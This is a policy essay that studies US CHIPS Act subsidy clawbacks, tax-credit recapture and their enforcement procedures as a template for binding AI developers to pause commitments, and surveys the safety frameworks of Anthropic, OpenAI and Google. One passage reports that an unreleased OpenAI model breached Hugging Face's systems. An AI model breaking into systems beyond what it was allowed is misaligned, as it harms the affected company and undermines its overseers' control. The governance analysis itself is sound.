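# Subsidy Clawbacks, from the CHIPS Act to State Job Deals, as a Model for AI Pause Obligations

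## What a subsidy clawback is and what an AI pause obligation would need from it

A subsidy clawback is a clause that obliges a company to repay public support if it breaks a condition of that support. A well-known example is in the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, under which the Commerce Department pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. In return, each company accepts a ten-year ban on expanding chip manufacturing in China and a few other countries, with some exceptions. If a company breaks the ban, the department can recover up to the full award, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on these conditions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that set up the programme's office. This applies even if the company has built the promised American factory.

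The programme grew out of worry about American dependence on East Asian factories. The US share of world chip fabrication capacity had fallen from around 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022. Congress authorised the grants in a defence act for fiscal year 2021 and provided $39 billion for them in August 2022. By the end of January 2025, the department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 factory projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

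A clawback might also hold an AI developer to a promise to stop training. Whether it would work depends on what kind of condition a pause is and on who holds the money when the developer breaks the promise.

### Clawbacks, holdbacks and conditions

- A clawback takes back support that the company already has. The CHIPS ban on expansion in China carries one, which the Commerce Department calls the Expansion Clawback.
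- Recapture is the tax-law form of a clawback: the tax authority adds a credit already claimed back onto the taxpayer's bill. The CHIPS Act also created an investment tax credit for chip factories (25 percent of capital costs at first, now 35 percent), and a company that claimed such a credit and then broke its conditions would meet the loss as a higher tax bill.
- A holdback is support that the funder has not yet paid or delivered, and can therefore withhold without recovering anything. The department pays CHIPS awards in stages, as companies complete agreed milestones, so the unpaid part of each award is a holdback.
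- A performance condition requires the recipient to do something, such as finish a factory.
- A negative condition forbids the recipient to do something, such as expand in China.

A company that has promised to build a factory has to show it before the next payment, so a failure to build is obvious. If the company has instead promised *not* to do something, it complies by default, and the funder has to find out if it stops complying. Holdbacks have a similar practical advantage over clawbacks, because the funder still has the money and can wait. With a clawback, the funder has to recover money from a company that may have spent it and may go to court.

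### A pause as a condition of public support

A pause obligation is a duty on an AI developer to stop specified training or deployment when a stated trigger occurs, and to stay stopped until stated conditions are met. The trigger is an event or a finding, such as test results showing that a model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. In the terms above, a pause is a negative condition that takes effect only when the trigger occurs.

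A government could attach such a condition to grants or to public compute, meaning computing capacity that it owns, pays for or allocates. If a developer kept training during the pause, its forfeit would be the money it had to repay, the support the government withheld and the access it would have had later.

The CHIPS ban restricts a side activity abroad, while a pause would stop a company's main business. A chipmaker that obeys the ban can still make and sell chips nearly everywhere, and the subsidised factory adds to its business. A frontier AI company's product is its next model, and competitors will release theirs whether or not it does. A chipmaker also knows on the day it signs when its ban starts and ends, while an AI developer would know neither date. The CHIPS experience is therefore useful evidence on how to write, monitor and enforce such a condition, but much weaker evidence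 that a company would give up its core activity to keep a grant.

### What the leading developers promise now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous capability levels and the safeguards the company will have in place when a model reaches them. These frameworks are largely voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI cover their duties under laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act in separate documents. OpenAI published its document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May (OpenAI, 2026).

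Anthropic used to make the strongest promise. Its first policy, in 2023, used a scale of "AI Safety Levels". PC Gamer quoted a passage saying that this scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company removed that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

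The remaining commitments depend on competitors. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, commits the company to delay development in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

In one situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither situation covers a close race against careless rivals, where most people would want a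 pause clause to work. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. In April, Anthropic (2026) also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, but this doesn't commit it to pausing.

OpenAI has kept the plainest wording for a pause commitment. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of danger (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself) and sets a "Critical" threshold in each. When a model reaches one, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This condition requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards, not to install them, although the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

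The 2025 edition also loosened OpenAI's position by allowing it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Fortune (2025) reported that this could extend to releasing a critical-risk model after a rival had released a similar one.

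OpenAI has since used the halt clause. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company described "great cost and delays to frontier research."

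Fortune (2026) connected the episode to the framework's commitment to pause, but OpenAI tied the two less closely. It presented the pause as a decision to slow down while it secured its research systems, after a different unreleased model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Some Astra training and evaluation already met the new security rules, and OpenAI held back much of the rest until it did too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The company had already said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, so the halt clause may not survive in its present form.

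Google's promise to pause was always softer, and Google has since dropped most of it. In the first version of its framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would either put further deployment or development on hold or add other protocols. The risk-acceptance rules in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead require deployment safeguards for models that could help attackers "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development."

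Development still depends on protecting the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) from theft, but Google can accept the same level of protection that others apply to similar models. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. A week later, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, as Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The hold did not restrict training.

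### Why a promise to pause is hard to believe

Suppose a developer promises today to stop training if a model crosses some line, and next year a model crosses it. If the company stops, it will lose revenue, staff and its place in the field, and it will lose most when a rival is close behind. Most of the safety benefit will go to other people, and that benefit may be small if the rival keeps training. So the company has a selfish reason to drop the promise, and also a fairly respectable one, which is that stopping may achieve little. The company also wrote the promise, decides whether the model has crossed the line, and can change the text. Rivals and governments can foresee all this, so they discount the promise from the start, and rivals then have less reason to hold back themselves.

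The companies describe the problem in much the same way. Anthropic explains its rewrite as a response to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Google says its safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. At the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common capability limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, though the proposal does not specify the first one. Altman and Brockman also reasoned that a lab holding back alone can lose ground.

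The loss of trust is already visible. After Anthropic's rewrite, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises. Giving them no weight goes too far, because OpenAI did stop some of its training at real cost. But OpenAI chose which runs to stop and when to restart them, and the stop lasted only two weeks. It is little evidence of how a company would behave six months into a pause with a competitor about to release.

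A stake is meant to give a developer a reason to keep its promise when it is tempted to break it. If a developer that continues training during a pause must repay a grant and lose access to public computers, it risks more than embarrassment, and outsiders can use the size of the loss to judge whether the promise is likely to hold. The stake needed can be calculated, and it may be discouragingly large. A contract also leaves fewer decisions to the developer, since a company cannot release itself from an agreement with a government by publishing a new version of it.

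None of this addresses Anthropic's argument that pausing alone may do harm. The threat of forfeiting a subsidy deters a company that wants to cheat, but it would also penalize a company for acting on a sincere belief that a lone pause is dangerous, which is a strange thing for a safety policy to do. Putting the same condition on every developer near the frontier could solve this, but a subsidy condition binds only the companies that take the subsidy.

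### The working parts

Any clawback, whether for chip factories or for AI training, needs six things.

- A forbidden act that both sides can recognise when it happens. The CHIPS rules measure factory capacity in units such as wafers per year. A pause clause would need a comparable measure of "training", including the small experimental runs that a developer may want to continue for safety work.
- Detection. CHIPS recipients must notify the Commerce Department of planned transactions that might break the ban. With a pause, somebody outside the company would have to be able to tell that the machines had stopped. Stopping them is quick: OpenAI has a mechanism that halts model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).
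- Judgment of whether a breach occurred. A pause clause needs a second judgment as well, on whether the trigger occurred. Under the present frameworks the companies make that finding themselves. At OpenAI an internal advisory group recommends and the leadership decides.
- Recovery, which means collecting the money or, with a holdback, declining to hand over the rest.
- Rules for amendment. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, each on its own authority. A contract needs the funder's consent to change, but funders do consent, and the CHIPS rules let the department negotiate a mitigation agreement after a breach of the expansion ban, under which it can waive repayment.
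- A stake large enough to matter to the company that might lose it. Samsung's CHIPS award of about $4.7 billion came to 12.8 percent of what it expected to invest in its Texas factories, and all it had to give up in return was some growth in China.

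## What the CHIPS Act forbids its recipients to do in China

Besides the Expansion Clawback, the CHIPS Act has a Technology Clawback, which limits the research and know-how a recipient shares with Chinese partners. A recipient that breaks either ban can lose its whole award. Congress wrote both into the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* section but defined few of the terms. Most of the definitions are in the Department of Commerce's final rule, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (September 2023). Each recipient also signs a required agreement that repeats the bans and records the factories it already has in the countries concerned.

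### The ban on expansion

For ten years from the date of its award, a recipient may not enter into any "significant transaction" that involves a "material expansion" of chipmaking capacity in a foreign country of concern. Those countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus any that the Secretary of Commerce adds. The ban most affects companies that already have factories there, and the Commerce Department estimated that there were fewer than ten. The investment tax credit carries a similar ban for ten years after the subsidised equipment enters service, so a company that takes both kinds of support may face more than ten years of restrictions.

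The ban covers the recipient's whole affiliated group, a term from tax law that generally means companies linked by 80 percent ownership. The tax definition normally leaves out foreign corporations, but Congress included them here because a chipmaker could otherwise have expanded through a Chinese subsidiary. A joint venture in which the recipient holds 60 percent is still outside the group. The ban applies if the recipient puts money into the venture, because that is the recipient's own transaction. If the venture expands on its own profits, the government would have to show, under general principles such as agency law, that the venture was acting for the recipient. The Department of Commerce reserved that argument in its final rule, but such a relationship is harder to prove than share ownership.

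The Act leaves the definition of a "significant" transaction to each required agreement, so the rule sets no general size threshold. The department expects the threshold to differ between companies. Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024), for example, has a separate annex for the guardrails.

"Material expansion" has a public definition. An existing factory expands materially if adding a cleanroom (the filtered space where chips are made), production line or other physical space raises its capacity by more than 5 percent above the figure in the required agreement. A series of small additions counts as a single addition. Building a new chip factory of any size is also a material expansion.

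The unit of capacity for a fabrication plant, or fab, is wafer starts per year. A wafer is the thin disc on which a fab makes many chips at once. The unit for packaging plants, which enclose finished chips, is packages per year. Companies that make chipmaking equipment, or raw materials such as polysilicon, do not count as semiconductor manufacturers. NIST explains in its guidance that the Expansion Clawback does not cover that work, so an equipment maker can accept an award and still build an equipment plant in China.

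If a Chinese fab has a recorded capacity of 1.2 million wafer starts a year, its owner may add enough space to raise that by 5 percent, or 60,000, over the full ten years. A company that uses 40,000 of this allowance in the third year has 20,000 left for the remaining seven. The limit applies to each fab separately, so a company with two such fabs could not add 120,000 wafer starts to one and leave the other unchanged.

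The recorded figure matters more than the percentage. The department bases it on past capacity, but if the company is still equipping or expanding a factory when it signs, the Secretary may instead record the planned capacity or something in between. Suppose the fab could process 900,000 wafers a year at signing, with more tools on order, and the agreement recorded the planned 1.2 million. The company could then go up to 1.26 million, 40 percent more than it could make when it accepted the award, without violating the ban. Ebrahimi (2023), in *CHIPS China Guardrails*, expected this flexibility to let some chipmakers raise production in China long after their awards, but also expected officials to check that a company had not made its plans with the subsidy in mind.

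### More room for older chips

The Act treats older technology, which it calls legacy semiconductors, more gently. The limits depend on the type of chip:

- Logic chips, such as processors, must belong to the 28-nanometre generation or older. The number is a rough label for how small the transistors are.
- DRAM, the working memory in computers, must have a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) of more than 18 nanometres.
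- NAND flash, used for storage, must have fewer than 128 layers and must not use certain emerging memory technologies.
- For packaging plants, anything short of advanced three-dimensional stacking qualifies.

A chip on the department's list of semiconductors critical to national security never counts as legacy, however old the process used to make it. The list includes radiation-hardened chips and silicon carbide chips, which, as commenters complained, have many civilian uses. The Secretary has to consider additions to the legacy category at least every two years and can add to the critical list, so the set of permitted chips may change during a company's ten-year restriction.

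An existing legacy factory is exempt from the ban until it undergoes "significant renovations", meaning new space or a new line that raises its capacity by 10 percent or more over the term. If the factory in the example made only legacy chips, its owner could add just under 120,000 wafer starts, about twice the ordinary allowance.

A company may also build a new legacy factory, or expand an old one further, if the output "predominately serves" the market of a country of concern, which means that at least 85 percent of the output by value goes into final products that people use or consume in that market. If a Chinese factory puts the company's chips in washing machines, the chips count towards the 85 percent when the machines are sold in Shanghai but not when they are exported to Germany.

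That makes the exception hard to use. Chipmakers told the department that they sell to device makers and distributors, who resell through long chains, so tracing each chip to its final user can be impossible. They asked to count chips by where they are first shipped, or at least to be protected if they misjudged the share in good faith. The department refused both requests, reasoning that a test based on the first buyer would miss chips that leave the country inside other goods, and that companies could build the tracking systems they lacked. It may be right about the loophole, but a company relying on this exception has to vouch for sales made by firms it may never have dealt with.

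### Better machines and better chips in the same building

Suppose the owner of the 1.2-million-wafer fab replaces its machines with faster ones in the same cleanroom, and capacity rises 12.5 percent, to 1.35 million wafers. That increase is well over the limit, but under the wording of the definition it is not a material expansion, because the company added no space. The department's reasons for choosing space as the test support this reading. Routine equipment upgrades do not ordinarily change cleanroom area, whereas wafer counts fluctuate, and area is much easier to monitor.

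Other passages in the same document suggest that upgrades do count toward the 5 percent allowance. When commenters asked for a higher threshold, the Department of Commerce replied that 5 percent was enough for ordinary upgrades, which would be an odd answer if upgrades did not count. Its economic analysis also describes upgrades as permitted only "if overall production capacity is not increased". That phrase may be left over from the department's draft of March 2023, which used nearly the same words and did count new equipment as expansion. The company would probably have the stronger argument, since the definition is the binding text, but with billions of dollars at stake it would be wise to ask the department first.

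A harder case is a company that fills an empty part of an existing cleanroom with new machines. The definition lists a "production line" alongside a cleanroom and "other physical space", so adding a line presumably counts even when the building stays the same size. But the rule doesn't define a production line, and a company that installs machines a few at a time could reasonably dispute when they became one.

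The Expansion Clawback allows a fab to move to a more advanced process because it measures capacity in wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production. If a NAND fab went from 128 layers to 256, each wafer would hold roughly twice as much data, but the fab's capacity under the rule would not rise. The department accepted the industry's point that improving technology is different from adding capacity. It left advanced processes to export controls, which separately restrict the tools a company can bring into China. The one drawback under the guardrails is that a fab that stops making legacy chips presumably loses the larger 10 percent allowance.

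A recipient can make far better chips in China without breaching the ban on expansion, just as an AI developer under a limit on training compute could still improve its algorithms.

### The ban on sharing technology

Under the Technology Clawback, a recipient may not knowingly carry out joint research or technology licensing with a "foreign entity of concern" during the term of its award if the work relates to technology that raises national security concerns. That term varies by award and can be shorter or longer than ten years. A recipient that deliberately avoids learning the facts is also treated as acting knowingly.

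Foreign entities of concern include:

- companies organised or based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea;
- companies elsewhere in which those countries' governments, companies or residents together hold 25 percent;
- companies on certain US blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List.

Citizens of the four countries count as foreign entities of concern only while they are in one of those countries, so a Chinese engineer working lawfully in the United States or South Korea does not. The sensitive technologies are the chips on the critical list, electronics under export control for national security or regional stability reasons, and anything else the Secretary of Commerce designates.

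A ban on "joint research" could easily cover ordinary business activities. Chip companies share designs with packaging contractors, repair machines they have sold and sit on standards committees with Chinese members. After hearing from the industry, the department exempted these activities, along with research inside a corporate group. It also exempted patent licences, because patents are already public. But it refused to exempt joint research based on published information, because the partners might still advance the technology together.

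The department also refused to limit the ban to companies already on export blacklists. Ebrahimi reports that the chipmaker TSMC and the Korean industry association had both requested that limit. The department wanted the ban to reach further than export controls, and NIST warns recipients that an export licence does not exempt them from it.

The ban does not apply to research or licensing that began before the Secretary identified the technology as sensitive. For the listed categories, that happened when the department published the final rule on 25 September 2023. The exemption covers only work recorded in the company's required agreement. One commenter had warned that companies might rush into new projects and then claim to have planned them earlier. The recording requirement makes that harder, and the Secretary can also insist that a company end a project before it receives an award.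 The rule does not limit how long a recorded project may continue or how much it may grow, so any such limit has to come from the individual agreement.

Congress applied the Expansion Clawback to the recipient's whole affiliated group but the Technology Clawback only to the recipient itself. A parent company could therefore have let a subsidiary collect the award while doing the forbidden research itself. The department's draft rule closed this gap by covering affiliates as well, but some commenters objected that the Act didn't authorize this. In the final rule, the department limited the statutory ban to the recipient and said it would add a contractual condition covering every company that controls the recipient, is controlled by it or shares a parent with it. The Secretary has discretion over the penalty when one of these related companies breaks the condition, but not when the recipient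 breaks the ban.

### How the wording changed

Some members of Congress had wanted much broader restrictions. The bipartisan National Critical Capabilities Defense Act would have had the government screen American investment in China across several industries. Ebrahimi attributes its failure to business opposition. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) contrasted the guardrails, which cover only funded projects, with the broad investment restriction Congress had first proposed.

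In 2022, Senator Tom Cotton proposed stricter guardrails that would have barred any transaction involving any expansion, with no exceptions for legacy chips and no power to waive repayment. These would have been easier to apply, since officials would not have had to judge whether an expansion was large enough to matter. They would also have stopped every recipient from expanding its Chinese factories for ten years, which might have deterred some chipmakers from joining the programme. Congress instead passed the version with the words "significant" and "material", and left the department to define them.

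The department published its draft in March 2023, received 27 submissions, and changed several of the main terms.

| Term | Draft, March 2023 | Final rule, as corrected in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant transaction | $100,000 or more, added up over the term | Set in each company's agreement |
| Group under the Expansion Clawback | Parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, at 50 percent of votes | Affiliated group, generally at 80 percent |
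| Expansion of an existing factory | More than 5 percent, through added space or equipment | More than 5 percent, through an added cleanroom, line or other space |
| New factory | Covered by general wording | Covered expressly |
| Capacity of a fab | Wafer starts per month | Wafer starts per year |
| Length of the Technology Clawback | Normally ten years | Term of the award |

The Department of Commerce had chosen a $100,000 threshold because it wanted a clear number that would catch even modest expansions. Commenters replied that this was far too low for an industry with such high capital costs. They had a point, because almost any equipment purchase would exceed the threshold, so the word "significant" would exclude almost nothing. The draft also required companies to keep records of every transaction above the threshold. The department dropped the number and said it expected to issue further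 guidance. This allowed more sensible thresholds for each company, but outsiders could no longer find the threshold in a published regulation.

The department changed the definition of "affiliate" because Congress had already written the tax-law group into the Expansion Clawback, so the draft's 50 percent test conflicted with the Act. The narrower group gave the department less protection against joint ventures, and it had to rely on the general legal principles described above.

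Most of the submissions came from companies and trade associations that stood to gain from looser terms, so their complaints about vagueness were partly bargaining. The department seems to have treated them that way, mostly accepting advice on how to measure expansion and refusing requests to allow more of it. According to Ebrahimi, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TSMC asked for the test based on cleanroom space, and the association also asked for yearly figures in place of monthly ones. The department granted both requests but kept the 5 percent limit and rejected proposals to raise the 10 percent limit for legacy factories to 15 or 25 percent.

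The department also kept the 85 percent test for local sales, although several commenters argued that "predominately" means more than half, or 70 percent at most. It answered that Congress had used 85 percent to define "predominantly engaged" in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation. One commenter who supported the figure still called it "somewhat arbitrary".

The new definition of material expansion also introduced a mistake. The draft had referred to the capacity of "a facility", which could be old or new. The final rule referred to growth in "an existing facility" above its recorded capacity, and an unbuilt factory has no recorded capacity. Under a literal reading, a recipient that could not expand a Shanghai fab by 6 percent could build a new one nearby. The rule took effect with this wording on 24 November 2023.

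The Department of Commerce's correction added "any construction of a new facility for semiconductor manufacturing" to the definition. It took effect on 28 December 2023, without another round of public comment. The department could show that it had meant to cover new factories from the start, because its explanation of the draft mentioned them and several commenters had proposed wording based on new construction. That agreement made the correction easy. The industry and the department had no such agreement about faster machines in an existing cleanroom, and the correction did not settle that question.

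## How a breach is reported, judged and repaid

The Department of Commerce's 2023 rule requires a CHIPS Act recipient to notify the Secretary of Commerce of any planned significant transaction, by itself or its affiliated group, that may involve a material expansion in a country of concern. This duty lasts for ten years from the date of the award and applies even if the recipient believes an exception covers the transaction. A recipient unsure whether faster machines count as an expansion is supposed to raise the matter before buying them. The rule also sets out the steps for judging a breach and recovering the money.

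The company's chief executive, president or an equivalent officer must certify that the notification is accurate and complete. The notification covers the parties to the deal, their owners and any other significant foreign involvement, such as financing. It also describes the factory's current chips, manufacturing process and capacity, and the company's plans for each. If the company relies on the exception for legacy chips that serve the local market, it must also document where the final products will end up. Knowingly giving false information is a federal crime, so certification exposes that officer personally to prosecution, which a repayment clause alone would not do.

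The department expected at most ten notifications a year and even fewer enforcement actions. It assumed that each notification would take a company two hours to prepare and four officials 20 hours apiece to review, and that ten reviews would cost the government about $110,000 in total. Two hours seems far too low for a company that has to show where 85 percent of its output goes.

Companies must also keep records of these transactions throughout the ten years and for seven years after any transaction that involves a material expansion. If a company expands in the ninth year, it must keep records into the sixteenth. Once the department tells a company that it has opened a review, the company must immediately preserve everything relevant, including documents that related companies hold.

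The penalties give a company good reason to consult the Secretary before it acts. If the Secretary finds that a planned transaction would break the ban, the company can drop the plan and keep its award. If the company has already gone ahead, stopping does not cancel the repayment. The rule requires repayment for the forbidden transaction but not for a missed notification, although a company's own agreement may penalize the latter.

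The Secretary can also open a review without a notification, based on any available information. Outsiders can send tips to the same email address companies use for notifications, so a case could begin with a competitor or a former employee. The department thought a secret expansion unlikely because new capacity needs expensive equipment and several years of work, and the trade press follows such projects closely. This reasoning is convincing for a new building in Shanghai, less so for a few extra machines in an existing cleanroom, and hardly at all for a research partnership.

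### From notification to final decision

The rule sets a series of deadlines for each side. The table shows the longest path for a suspected breach of the expansion ban if no deadline is extended or paused.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary accepts the notification, or opens a review unprompted | No limit | 0 |
| Secretary makes an initial determination | 90 days | 90 |
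| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 14 days | 104 |
| Secretary makes a final determination | 60 days from the request | 164 |
| Company's chief executive certifies that the transaction has stopped | 45 days | 209 |

If the company does not ask for reconsideration, the initial determination becomes final after 14 days, and the certificate is due by day 149. A request for reconsideration goes back to the Secretary because the rule provides no separate appeal body. When a review begins, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, but neither has a veto.

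Day 0 may come well after the company sends its notification, because the department first checks that the notification is complete and can reject it or ask for more information. One commenter wanted a ten-day limit on this check, but the department refused because a company might send a large amount of material.

The Secretary's deadlines also stop running whenever the Secretary asks the company for more information during a review, and they resume only when the Secretary decides that the answer is sufficient. Suppose the department sends questions on day 30, the company replies on day 50, and the department accepts the reply as sufficient on day 70. The initial determination is then due on day 130, and the longest path to a final decision grows from 164 days to 204. The rule doesn't limit the number of requests, so a review has no real maximum length. It also doesn't treat a missed deadline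 as approval.

A lapse in appropriations, when Congress has not funded the department and much of it may shut down, also stops the Secretary's deadlines but not the company's. A company that receives an adverse initial determination just before a shutdown must still ask for reconsideration within 14 days. NIST allows extensions of the company's deadlines only by written agreement with the Secretary, which may be hard to obtain while the office is closed.

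The rule does not require a company to wait for the department's decision before it starts building, but a company that wrongly assumes it qualifies for an exception will have broken the ban. For a chip factory, the lack of a duty to wait probably matters little, because 164 days is short compared with the years an expansion takes. But a frontier training run can finish in a few months. If a pause clause copied these deadlines, a developer could notify the government of a forbidden run and finish it before the final decision. The clause would therefore need a much faster judgment or a duty to stop while the judgment is pending.

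### When the Secretary can waive repayment

A company that breaks the ban on expansion must normally repay the full award, however small the breach. The Secretary can reduce or waive this penalty if the company signs a mitigation agreement, which amends its required agreement to contain the risk to national security. The two sides can negotiate the mitigation agreement before or after the transaction, and the Secretary must again consult Defense and the Director of National Intelligence.

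Suppose the owner of the Chinese fab in the earlier example has built a cleanroom that adds 8 percent to its capacity. The department might let the owner keep the cleanroom if it leaves part of the space empty or uses it only for older chips. These terms are guesses, because the rule does not list acceptable measures or give a test for how much to waive. The agreement only has to be "appropriate", and the company has to comply with it. If the company breaks the agreement, the Secretary may recover the whole award but doesn't have to.

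NIST tells recipients that it will grant no exemptions or special licences but will consider mitigation agreements where feasible. A company that negotiates such an agreement before it expands has obtained conditional permission for one transaction, which is close to a special licence.

A Technology Clawback case, by contrast, starts when the Secretary opens a review, because recipients have no general duty to announce research or licensing in advance. The company then has three business days to supply any information the department requests, unless the Secretary grants it longer. The Secretary has no deadline for the initial determination. After that, the company again has 14 days to ask for reconsideration. The final determination is due 45 days after the initial one, which leaves the Secretary 31 days if the company uses all 14.

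Once the Secretary makes a final determination of a breach, the company cannot save its award by ending the research, and the Secretary cannot waive repayment. A commenter asked for a mitigation process like the one for expansions. The Department of Commerce answered that it had no choice, because under the Act the Secretary "shall recover the full amount of an award". The Department kept discretion only over breaches by related companies, which it covered by contract.

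The Secretary may have more discretion than the word "shall" suggests. Under the rule, the Secretary "may" open a review of a technology deal and "may" make an initial determination, and has no duty to recover the money until there is a final one. An official who thinks a multi-billion-dollar penalty is absurd for a minor licensing agreement can therefore decline to make a finding. In an expansion case, the Secretary must make an initial determination once a review is open, but can then negotiate the penalty.

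Discretion over the penalty lets officials match it to the harm, and they may be more willing to find a breach if doing so does not oblige them to impose a ruinous penalty. But companies can anticipate the bargaining. A chipmaker whose American factory the government badly wants will expect gentle terms, so the threat of full repayment will deter it less. An AI developer that the government relied on would be in a similar position. A mandatory penalty would give the developer less room to bargain, but only if the clause also required the government to decide whether a breach had occurred.

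### Suspending payments and collecting the debt

The department's fastest sanction is to suspend further payments, which it may do as soon as the Secretary makes an initial determination that the company has broken either ban. In an expansion case that takes the full time allowed, the department can start withholding money on day 90 but cannot claim any back until day 164 at the earliest. Suspension hurts most when a company has just broken ground, because most of its award is still unpaid. Once a company has met its last milestone, the department has nothing left to withhold.

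After a final determination of a breach, the money the company has received becomes a debt to the US government unless the Secretary waives recovery. The company's agreement sets the payment deadline. If the company misses it, the department can try to collect the debt itself, refer the matter to the Justice Department, or both. Other remedies remain available, including civil or criminal penalties and any others the agreement provides.

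Interest starts only on the date of the Secretary's final notification that the company broke the ban. If a company receives $1 billion in 2025, breaks the ban in 2027 and receives the final notification at the end of 2030, it owes $1 billion and no interest for the five years it held the money, three of them after the breach. Any delay before the final notification lengthens this interest-free period, whether it comes from concealment, late discovery or an unanswered question that has paused the review period, so the company that notifies the department promptly gets the shortest one.

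A government may also hesitate to demand repayment if it fears that the company will abandon the factory it subsidized. The department concluded that chipmakers were "highly unlikely" to abandon finished or ongoing projects, because a fab's costs are mostly fixed, so a company that has built one will want to run it, and because customers have often bought capacity in advance. This reasoning is strong for a completed factory but weaker for a project that has barely begun, since most of the fixed costs still lie ahead. The department also acknowledged that losing the award might affect a recipient's willingness or ability to continue.

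### The second ban, in the tax code

The investment tax credit in section 48D of the tax code has its own rules for breaches of its ban on expansion. Congress raised the credit from 25 to 35 percent in 2025, as the Congressional Research Service reports. The Treasury and the IRS (2024) published final regulations on the credit in October 2024, and these took effect on 23 December, according to the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2024).

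If a company claims the credit and then makes a forbidden expansion within ten years of putting the subsidised property into service, it must repay the whole credit on that property as extra tax. It also cannot claim the credit for the year of the expansion.

In the regulations' worked example, a company starts using $1 million of qualifying property in January 2025 and claims a credit of $250,000. In December 2026, it makes a forbidden expansion and does not reverse it after the IRS objects. Its tax for 2026 rises by $250,000, and it can claim no credit for that year. At the present rate of 35 percent, the repayment on the same property would be $350,000. A company in the middle of a large building programme could lose more from being denied the current year's credit than from the repayment. If it had $10 billion of qualifying investment in the year of the breach, it would forgo $3.5 billion.

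Each new batch of equipment has its own ten-year period, so a company extends the ban each time it adds equipment. A project qualifies for the credit only if construction begins by the end of 2026. Under a safe harbour in the regulations, a project begun that year can enter service as late as the end of 2036 without its owner having to show that work was continuous. The ban for that property would then last until 2046. By contrast, the grant's ban on expansion would end in 2034 for a company that signed a CHIPS award in 2024.

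The IRS has no equivalent of a mitigation agreement, so it cannot let a company keep half the credit in return for a promise of good behaviour. But it must let the company keep the whole credit if the company shows, within 45 days of an IRS determination and notice, that it has ceased or abandoned the transaction. Unlike the grant rule, this applies to transactions that have already happened as well as to planned ones. On paper, a company could therefore expand, wait for the IRS to notice, and stop without losing any credit. The regulations do bar companies from using a series of transactions to get around the ban.

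It is less clear what a company would have to do to "cease" a transaction once a new cleanroom is running. Commenters asked the Treasury to accept evidence such as cancelled contracts, withdrawn work permits or a board resolution. Such evidence would work best for a project that is still being planned. The Treasury declined to list any acceptable evidence because it considered the question "inherently factual" and thought a list would create more uncertainty. The IRS therefore has considerable discretion over proof, though it has none over the size of the penalty.

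Treasury conceded more on jointly owned factories, after commenters objected that a company should not lose its credit because of something a partner did elsewhere. In another of its examples, four companies own equal shares of a partnership that buys $1 million of equipment, and each claims a credit on its quarter. All four face recapture if the partnership expands in China, but if one partner expands there independently, only that partner does.

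A company with both a grant and the credit has to satisfy two agencies. Commenters asked for a single body to judge both bans. The Treasury replied that the statute didn't allow this, and the Commerce Department promised only to consider it. The Treasury did agree that, for a company with a required agreement, that agreement's definition of "significant transaction" also applies to the tax ban. It also adopted several definitions from the Commerce Department's rule, including that of a legacy chip. But the tax rules measure growth from the factory's capacity when the subsidised property enters service, while the grant rules measure it from the capacity in the agreement. The same expansion could therefore break one ban but not the other.

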